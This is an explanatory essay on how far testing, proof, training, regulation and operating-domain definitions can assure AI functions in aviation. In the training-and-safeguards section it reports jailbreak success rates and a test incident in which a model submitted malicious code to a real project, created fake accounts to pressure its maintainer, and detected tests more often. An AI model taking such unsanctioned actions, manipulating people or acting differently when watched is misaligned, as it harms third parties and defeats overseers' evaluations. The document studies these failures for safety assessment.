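The limit on what tests can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, so no single figure applies to every case. Other writers often said the 1993 paper put this limit at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had proposed no such figure.

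### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini found that, for an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

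A strong prior belief improves the result, but the assessor has to justify it. In an example from the same paper, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours with only a thousand hours of testing must more or less believe that figure before testing begins. A developer's track record gives limited support. If a method has met its target in all of n projects, its chance of meeting it again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing the target.

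Few assessors can honestly describe their belief as a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some value, and then calculates with the least favourable distribution that fits it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives figures for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a manufacturer needs about 275 million miles without a death. The conservative Bayesian figure is 69 million, but only for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers.

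Bishop and colleagues propose that a manufacturer make a smaller claim instead of trying to prove a tiny failure rate before launch. It might claim that a small fleet has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident, then enlarge the fleet as safe operation accumulates. They call this bootstrapping, and they call the period that the claim covers the confidence horizon. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 9,000 hours without an accident support 90% confidence that the next 1,000 will also be accident-free. A fleet that doubles in size uses up those 1,000 hours in half the time, so the manufacturer has to control its growth.

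Bootstrapping seems a sensible way to introduce the runway detector on a few aircraft. It is much less suitable for a function that can cause a catastrophe, because airline passengers would be unlikely to accept a 10% chance of a crash somewhere in the fleet. Bootstrapping also works only if next year's demands resemble last year's. Winther and Fredriksen, who apply the 1993 papers to AI, conclude that it only partly eases the problem.

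The remaining doubt about a safety claim can matter more than the claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands. If the claim is wrong, the assessor thinks that the rate is at worst one in a thousand. The probability of an accident on the next demand is then at most

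0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would change next to nothing. An unknown profile is an obvious source of such doubt. Safe operation reduces it slowly. In another of their examples, with 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000, a system needs 1,000 accident-free demands before the bound falls to one in 10,000.

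Conservative calculations can also be too optimistic when the records are poor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Suppose the log records one failure but not which kind. If the analysis ignores the distinction, further failure-free operation can restore 95% confidence. Taking the distinction into account can increase the amount of operation needed about a thousandfold, and under weaker starting assumptions no amount is enough.

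Salako and Muhammad also examine the usual assumption that demands are independent of one another. If the assessor has some doubt about this, confidence in the worst case first rises with the length of the failure-free run and later falls towards zero, because a long stretch of easy conditions can produce a perfect record for a system that fails too often overall. Their results apply only until a significant software update or a change of environment, unless the assessor adds a model of how the change affects failures. An airline whose supplier replaced the crew assistant's model every few months would have little time to build up a record for each version.

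### Harder, faster and simulated tests

A structural engineer can load a beam beyond anything it will carry in service and infer that it will bear ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this inference rarely works for software, because it requires an identifiable stress, such as weight, and a smooth response to that stress. Programs fail on particular combinations of events that may not look extreme. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs.

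Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, has the same strength and limit. If testers break the crew assistant with 30% of their prompts, that rate reflects their skill, and an airline can learn little from it about how often its pilots will see a failure. Testers can correct for choosing difficult cases by weighting each case by how often it occurs in use (importance sampling), but they need the operational profile to calculate those weights.

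Running tests faster helps more. Butler and Finelli noted that their argument does not hold for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion target would take about 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second.

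The crew assistant may fall under the exception. If crews ask it one question per flight hour, three billion test questions correspond to three billion flight hours, and many computers can run them in parallel. But somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. At one minute per answer, that is 50 million hours of checking, or about 25,000 years of full-time work for one person. Another AI could check faster, but if it makes the same mistake as the assistant, it will pass the wrong answer no matter how many times the question comes up.

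Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether an output is correct. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists related problems, including the labour of labelling test data, the lack of adequate coverage measures, and tests that have little in common with real deployment. For example, if a simulator never produces glare from a wet runway, even a billion hours of simulation won't show how the runway detector performs in it.

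### From an aircraft target to a model's test score

Testing works much better when the system can tolerate a less reliable component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support that figure. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

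Pai shows how an applicant might derive a requirement for a neural network from a modest target of this kind. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. After dividing the allowed risk among the system's parts, Pai permits the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

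The detector examines twelve images as the aircraft approaches and reports a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the chance of a miss on one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This equals 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is thus good enough, because the system combines twelve looks.

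Pai then calculates that the developers need about 26,400 test images to have at most one chance in a thousand (δ) that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012 (ε). The formula is ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²). Each image must be an independent sample from a distribution that represents real use.

This calculation links a model's score to aircraft safety, a step that conventional guidance repeatedly leaves out, but it depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next. Twelve images taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same fog. In the extreme case, where the network finds the sign in all twelve or in none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that the detector fails on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the target. The true failure rate presumably lies between this figure and the one that assumes independence, and an applicant could estimate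 it by testing on whole approaches instead of separate images.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Developers usually report the abilities of general-purpose models as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score gives a failure rate only for a profile in which each benchmark question is equally likely and no other question comes up. The k bound cannot extend this result to a real use unless the questions are a random sample from that use.

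A benchmark score can overstate or understate how often a model will fail in use. Benchmarks often use hard questions to separate strong models from weak ones, so a model that gets a third of them wrong might almost never fail on an airline crew's routine questions. Another model might do well on the benchmark but badly on questions about one airline's own procedures.

Benchmarks are also far too small to show that failures are as rare as aviation requires. If a benchmark is a random sample of crews' questions and the assistant answers all 1,000 correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its error rate of 3 in 1,000. At one question per flight hour, with crews acting on every answer, that bound is 30,000 times the limit for a hazardous failure. The score also counts all wrong answers equally, however severe their effects would be.

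In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar conclusion about foundation models, the large models on which others build products. They argue that closed-box tests, including random tests and red-teaming, give very low confidence, and that developers should work through representative applications in detail. This would give failure rates for those applications, but a customer with a different use would still have to find out how much its own pattern of use differs from theirs.

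Scores are more useful for ruling a model out. If the assistant gets 2% of a fair sample of crew questions wrong, and crews would act on every answer, that error rate is enough to reject it.

An airline could collect a fair sample by running a trial in which crews ask the assistant real questions but do not act on the answers. A log of 300,000 questions without a dangerous error would support a claimed rate of at most one in 100,000 per question, which at one question per flight hour matches the limit for a major failure. But the pattern of use might change after the trial. Pilots who have found the assistant dependable on easy questions are likely to start asking harder ones, and the log would contain few of those.

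## Proposals for making AI safe across all uses

A trial log cannot cover questions pilots have not yet asked. Some researchers therefore want assurance about the model itself that would hold for new questions. They have proposed mathematical proof, better training, rules based on what a model can do, and licences like those of human pilots. Each proposal might establish something useful about a model even if, as some critics hold, the phrase "safe model" is ill-formed.

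### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful AI to supply a mathematical guarantee of safety, because testers find only the failures they happen to trigger. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

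The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees they want.

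The proof covers only what happens inside the world model. Suppose the verifier shows that the system violates the specification with probability at most v. Harm can still occur if the world model is wrong (probability w) or if the specification allows something harmful (probability s), so

P(harm) ≤ v + w + s

Even a perfect proof, with v = 0, leaves w and s unchanged. If the world model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong in a way that matters during a flight hour, the proof supports a claimed failure probability of about one in 100,000 for that hour, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

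Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a system that acts in steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A flight controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the controller is guaranteed to meet its specification for an hour with a probability of only about 96.5%. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. These are worst-case figures, since an error in the model will often do no harm.

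One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, because an engineer who relies on tests also assumes that next year's approaches will resemble last year's, and may never write that down. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because people may be unable to inspect the model inside such an AI. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the models that AI agents learn and plan with, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

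Writing the specification may be the harder part. A specification that covered every use would have to encode everything people might want in every context, which is the highest level on the paper's scale for specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how difficult this becomes in open-ended settings, giving the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to identify the network's beliefs.

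The world model also has to include people. The paper suggests describing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. For the crew assistant, that set might include a pilot who acts on every answer without checking, in which case the assistant must never give a dangerously wrong answer. If the applicant leaves this pilot out, somebody has to show that real pilots always check the answers.

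In practice, the guarantee applies to a particular use of the AI. The paper's example, a self-driving car, has a stated set of driving scenarios, a monitor that checks whether the car is still within them, and a backup system with a smaller specification for when it isn't.

The main successor, a programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and originally directed by Dalrymple, has become narrower too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that one strand was meant to produce a general-purpose workflow for putting frontier AI under such guarantees. The agency cancelled that strand in 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a revised plan, also called *Safeguarded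 AI*, in May 2026. It moves £18 million into verification tools for particular applications, beginning with cybersecurity. That field has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

The plan changed because of the pace of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that general guarantees are impossible. But Ammann also writes that an international agreement to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

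### How far network verification has come

The verifier is the component that has advanced most. Researchers enter their verifiers in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must either prove the property or find a counterexample. The property is often local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given image alters the label the network assigns to it.

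The leading tools start with the range of values each input may take and calculate, layer by layer, the range each neuron can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the property holds. But simple bounds are too loose. If two neurons always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a method that treats them separately can only place it between −1 and 1. Better tools keep track of such links. When the bounds are still too loose, these tools split the problem into cases, for instance one where a neuron is active and one where it isn't, and calculate tighter bounds for each.

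The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems settled. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

These results are impressive, but the properties are modest. The competition included image classifiers that one of the organisers had trained specifically to make proofs easier, and the table gives figures for three of them. The allowed change is how far each colour value in the image may shift, on a scale of 0 to 255.

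| Image set | Allowed change | Correct on the original image | Provably correct for every allowed change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training for robustness to larger changes makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, and even a shift of 8 is small compared with what dusk or a wet lens does to a picture. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* criticized the field for mostly studying small changes with exact mathematical limits, when practical ones come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Verification is also difficult for properties that have no formula. A tool can prove that no shift of 2 will make the runway detector miss the runway in one particular photograph,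 but it can't prove that the detector will find the runway in every photograph that contains one, because nobody can yet define that set mathematically.

Verification is more useful when a few numbers describe the whole situation. One network in the competition, for aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Its inputs are physical quantities, so a proof can cover a whole range of encounters between aircraft instead of only inputs close to one example. Other problems in the competition require a proof that covers every state of a simple control system with two to six variables.

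Language models are much harder to certify. The largest experiment in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) on a language model of practical size used versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It produced guaranteed bounds for attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others, in the first two layers. The bounds hold only for inputs very close to a handful of samples, and they do not cover the text the model produces.

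*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives one reason why covering all inputs is so difficult. With a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words), there are Vⁿ inputs of n tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Verification becomes practical only if the inputs follow some structure, such as a formal grammar. An airline could restrict the crew assistant to questions of the form "landing distance for runway X at weight Y". That might make a proof feasible, but it would also narrow the assistant's use.

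### Whether specification is now the only bottleneck

Proofs used to be expensive because few engineers could write them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding agents could make them cheap enough to use on many pieces of infrastructure that nobody could previously afford to verify. A small, conventional program can check every step of a proof, so an airline would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. ARIA adds that proofs make cheating harder. Code can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Trust then concentrates, as Ammann puts it, in the specification and the assumptions around it, which people still have to examine.

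This seems broadly right for ordinary software. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe a "semantic gap" between the function people intend and the one they specify. The gap widens as the environment becomes less predictable and as machines take over decisions that once relied on human judgement. A proof that the 737 MAX's flight-control software met its requirements would not have prevented the aircraft's fatal crashes.

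Neural networks present obstacles besides specification. A prover can succeed only if the statement is true. If the crew assistant sometimes gives a wrong landing distance, no prover can show that it never does, however much computing power is available. Most network verifiers also do not yet produce proofs that an independent program can check, so for now users have to trust the tools. The competition's organisers describe such proofs as a longer-term goal. They recorded 94 incorrect or incomplete results for the tool in fourth place, one for the winner and none for Vibecheck. But they usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

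Another possibility is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as verified code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among the routes to guaranteed safety and illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. Runway detection is more like recognising a person than steering a rocket, so this method is less likely to work for it.

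Two papers argue that the obstacles are permanent. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. A regulator can still refuse whatever the verifier cannot certify, which would exclude some safe systems but would not cause any unsafe ones to be approved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, that only a system that is no longer general can be certified safe to persist. The argument concerns a verifier that is never wrong, always gives an answer and runs in reasonable time, but certification has never needed a verifier that always gives an answer.

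### Training and safeguards

Developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on training and safeguards instead of proof. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out objectives, rules and default behaviours for its models. Filters block some of the remaining dangerous inputs and outputs, and testers look for ways round both the training and the filters. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, examine these methods in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*.

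The great advantage of training is that it applies even to uses nobody foresaw. If a developer trains a model to indicate when it lacks an answer, an airline, a hospital and a railway all benefit. There is also evidence of progress. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024 and trained to write out reasoning before it answers, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's training) much better than the earlier GPT-4o.

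But the remaining failure rates were high. McDermid and colleagues compare jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent with safety-critical targets of one failure in a million operations or fewer. A rate of 10% is 100,000 times too high. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because jailbreak tests use hostile prompts and airline pilots aren't trying to make their assistant fail. McDermid and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the use. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that attacks had since become more difficult, but that users could still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

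In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

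In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it frequently treated the targets as part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for doing so. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

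The testers had created unusual conditions by leaving internet access on and switching off the safeguards against hacking, so the complete product might behave differently. Still, the incident shows that a model's correct answer about whether an action is harmful is weak evidence that the model will not take the action. An airline could get perfect answers from the crew assistant to a thousand questions about safe procedures and still learn little about what the assistant would do if it could change the flight plan.

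Later models may be better, but this is hard to establish. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also identified the exercise as a test more often, so some of the improvement could disappear outside tests.

Adding filters helps only to the extent that they fail independently of the model. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in 100 requests and a filter independently misses one dangerous answer in 100, a dangerous answer would get through once in 10,000 requests. McDermid and colleagues warn that a filter built from the same model may share its limitations. The filter could then miss the same answers that the model gets wrong, and the rate could stay near one in 100.

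### Rules that follow capability

Capability-based regulation is based on what a model could do, whoever uses it. AI companies' own safety frameworks already work this way. As McDermid and colleagues report, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's levels are loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Under capability-based regulation, the state would set and enforce the levels. Dalrymple and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which developers would have to demonstrate safety once a model passes a threshold.

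One main argument for these proposals is that a model can be dangerous before anyone proposes a use for it. Mythos 5 attacked a real project during a test. No airline or hospital had proposed a use, so a regulator that reviews uses would have had nothing to review. The other main argument is that the developer can inspect the model's weights and training data, which an airline usually cannot. It would also be wasteful for the regulators of aircraft, ships and medicines to examine the same model separately for its ability to help with a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues note that the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks beyond shipping.

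The objection to capability thresholds is that a model's capability may not indicate how dangerous it is in a particular use. A small, old model that gives a wrong stopping distance could cause a crash even if it is far below any threshold for weapons or hacking. A far more capable model might be harmless in the same cockpit if it can only choose which page of a manual to display. A capability level also doesn't measure how often a model fails, which is what the aviation limits restrict.

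Capability is also hard to measure. If testers cannot get a model to do something dangerous, they may not have been skilled enough. AISI therefore has developers' filters switched off for some tests, which gives a better picture of the model's underlying abilities but a worse one of the product customers will use. Capability rules seem well suited to deciding which models need close attention and strong security, but an aviation regulator cannot use them to decide whether to approve the crew assistant.

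### Licensing an AI like a pilot

Aviation regulators already approve general-purpose intelligence when they license human pilots. A US airline pilot normally needs about 1,500 flight hours, must pass written, practical and medical examinations, and has regular checks afterwards. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, has proposed adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. An AI might take a knowledge test, work under supervision for a set number of hours and then be retested periodically.

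The idea is attractive because nobody has to write a complete specification of good flying. An AI is also easier to examine than a person in some ways. Examiners could put it through a million simulated engine failures, and if every aircraft runs an identical copy, a result for one copy applies to all.

But examiners trust pilots mainly because of what they know about people in general, not because of the test hours. By the rule of three, 1,500 hours without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below one per 500 hours, and a rate that high would be unacceptable for an airline. Examiners also know that a candidate who handles an engine failure calmly will almost certainly realise that a runway full of cattle is unusable, although nobody tests for it, and that candidates want to survive the flight. They have no comparable background knowledge about a language model, which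 may answer a hard question correctly and then fail on an easy one.

Using copies of one model also removes the protection that aviation gets from having pilots with different weaknesses. One pilot may notice a warning that the other overlooks, but two copies of a model that receive the same input are likely to overlook it together. If an airline replaced its 5,000 pilots with copies of one model, they would all share the same weaknesses, and a rare kind of weather could expose a fault across the whole fleet on the same night.

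Licensing also relies on the holder changing slowly, as pilots do between checks. A supplier can replace a model overnight, so the regulator would have to license each version and decide how many of the previous version's supervised hours still count. The oral part of the examination would also be of little use if, as with Mythos 5, a model's correct answers about harm do not predict how it behaves.

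Pilots' licences are less general than the proposal suggests. An airline pilot needs a separate rating for each type of large jet, and another for flying in cloud. If regulators followed this model closely, they would license an AI for particular aircraft and conditions, which is close to approving a use.

### Combining upstream and downstream work

McDermid and colleagues take a middle position. They call work on the general model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a system in its setting "downstream" safety. In their view, upstream work should supply information for downstream assessments and, separately, address risks that cross sectors.

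They doubt that upstream work can replace a downstream assessment, partly because of experience with much simpler products. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in some combination. Covering even these few arrangements proved harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has more uses than anyone can list.

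The link between the two would be a catalogue of the ways a model can depart from what people intend. Safety engineers already use something like this for chemical plants in hazard and operability studies, where they ask what would happen if each flow were missing, unwanted, too large or of the wrong substance. For the crew assistant, the equivalents might be an answer that leaves out a step in a procedure, adds one, or comes from the manual for another version of the aircraft. The developer's tests could show which of these errors the model makes and what triggers them. The airline's engineers would then work out what each error could do in flight and add protection where necessary.

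General warnings must be made specific to be useful. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from those in the training data. McDermid and colleagues ask what that means for a car developed in France and driven in Germany. An engineer would need to know which road signs differ, whether similar signs have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

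They suggest dividing the regulators' work the same way. A national AI regulator would deal with the general model and with failures that could affect many sectors at once, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing together. The aviation or maritime regulator would assess uses in its own field, draw on the national regulator's knowledge, and report back any problem with wider implications.

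This arrangement keeps what is useful in the other proposals. A proof about a network, the results of an attack test or a measured capability can each serve as evidence about the model, but none has to show that every use is safe. The arrangement also resembles how regulators already treat aircraft engines.

Much of the proposal by McDermid and colleagues is still a research plan. They describe their catalogue of deviations as speculative, because departures from intended behaviour are harder to define when a system has a general purpose than when it has a narrow one. They also note that engineers do most safety analysis by hand, which would be far too slow for the number of applications and the pace of change, so they suggest using general-purpose AI to search for its own failure modes.

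## Operating domains: defining where an AI function may be used

Before a downstream assessment can begin, someone must write down the conditions in which the AI function is designed to work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from automated driving, where the standard SAE J3016 uses it for restrictions such as road type, weather and time of day. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

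Before approval, developers use the operating domain to decide which data to collect and which tests to run. After approval, the crew or a monitor can compare the actual conditions with it. Both uses depend on limits precise enough for someone to tell whether a given situation is inside them.

### EASA's two layers

Aircraft manufacturers have long listed operating conditions, but EASA considers the usual lists too informal for AI. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for two domains. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, in terms a pilot would recognise. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the AI component, which is the trained network and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The ODD has to be more detailed because developers use it to select data. For example, a pilot needs to know that a runway detector works in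 daylight, but developers also need to consider the brightness of the images the network receives, which depends partly on the camera.

The terms are easy to confuse. The car industry's operational design domain (ODD) corresponds to EASA's operational domain (OD), according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Carmakers usually build their domains from driving scenarios, while *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data.

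The ODD may be narrower than the OD if the network performs too poorly in part of the OD, and the rest of the system must then operate without the network in that part. Occasionally the ODD is wider in some respect, because training on conditions beyond the OD's limits can improve the network's performance near them.

EASA also wants the ODD to include the distribution of conditions, not only their ranges, because an airline that flies mostly near dusk could see more failures than the tests suggested without leaving the domain.

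### A domain for the runway detector

EASA's concept paper includes a worked example of a similar product, a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. The system uses a camera on the nose of a light aircraft to find paved runways in daylight and clear weather. The parameters of the whole system's operating domain include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The network's domain adds image brightness and contrast.

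An applicant for the runway detector might start with a table like this one, in which the figures are only illustrative.

| Parameter | Whole system (OD) | Network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 3 km | At least 5 km |
| Sun | Above the horizon | At least 10° above the horizon and 20° away from the camera's line of sight |
| Runway | Paved, with standard markings | Same |
| Distance to runway | 0.5 to 5 km | 0.3 to 6 km |
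| Camera | Working | Brightness, contrast and blur within measured limits |

When visibility is between 3 and 5 km, the aircraft is inside the system's domain but outside the network's. The aid should then tell the pilots that no runway position is available. In the distance row, the network's domain is the wider one, because developers train the network slightly beyond the distances at which pilots will use it. Some limits also depend on each other. A camera cannot see a runway 5 km away if visibility is 3 km, so the permitted distance has to shrink with the visibility.

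Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a procedure for making such tables. Developers first describe the users and what they will do with the system, then define the system's OD and divide it into functions. For each function a network performs, they derive an ODD, which helps them choose the network's inputs. Each row of the table states whether a condition is included or excluded. The ODD has extra columns for the distribution of each parameter and the sensor that measures it, so a reviewer can trace a limit on the network back to a condition of flight.

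Werner and colleagues applied the procedure to PYCASX, a research system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Its OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the height difference between the two aircraft, so the developers replaced absolute altitude with that difference. Werner and colleagues report that the resulting ODD is more detailed than others for the same application.

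A more detailed list of conditions is useful, but it may still be incomplete. In this format, any condition missing from the operating domain (OD) table is assumed to be irrelevant to the system. Developers have to validate that assumption, but they can't check whether a condition matters until someone has thought of it.

Images make this harder. The Daedalean system's network receives pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture consists of 786,432 numbers. A domain with ten parameters summarises a picture very roughly. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background. For example, two pictures could have the same visibility, sun angle, distance and brightness, but only one might show a long, pale solar farm beside the runway.

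Developers then collect images across the domain. In EASA's example, annotators marked the four corners of the runway in each image. The developers divided the data by runway so that the test set included runways the network had not trained on. Otherwise, the network might score well by memorising the buildings around a few airports. A separate group assembled the test set, and the developers could not access it while they worked on the network.

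### Covering the domain

The applicant must next show that the data leave no important gaps. One method that EASA suggests is to divide each parameter into ranges, so that the domain becomes a set of boxes, and count the examples in each box. With five parameters and ten ranges each, there are 10⁵ or 100,000 boxes. With ten parameters there are

10¹⁰ = 10,000,000,000

An aircraft taking one picture per second would need about 317 years to collect a picture for each of ten billion boxes, even if every picture fell in a new box. In practice most would not, because a single approach produces hundreds of pictures of the same runway with the sun in nearly the same position.

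*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method meant to make the task manageable by removing boxes before testing.

1. Group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation might become one parameter.
2. Work out how the parameters depend on each other, distinguishing physical laws from statistical patterns in data.
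3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
4. Divide the remaining space into boxes, with smaller ones where the parameter is more critical.
5. Check whether at least one test falls in every box, and list the empty ones.

Coverage is the number of covered boxes divided by the number that remain after step 3, and it must equal 1. Developers turn each empty box into a new test and repeat the check.

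The DLR team tried this on VerticalCAS, another collision-avoidance system. They divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. These four parameters give about 6.1 million combinations, not counting a fifth parameter, the system's previous advice to the pilots.

Many of these combinations cannot physically become dangerous. In this domain, each aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so their vertical separation can shrink by at most 6,400 feet per minute, or about 530 feet in five seconds. If two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart vertically five seconds before they pass, they will still be more than 900 feet apart when they do. The team reports that its method removed roughly 60% of the space and kept every combination relevant to safety.

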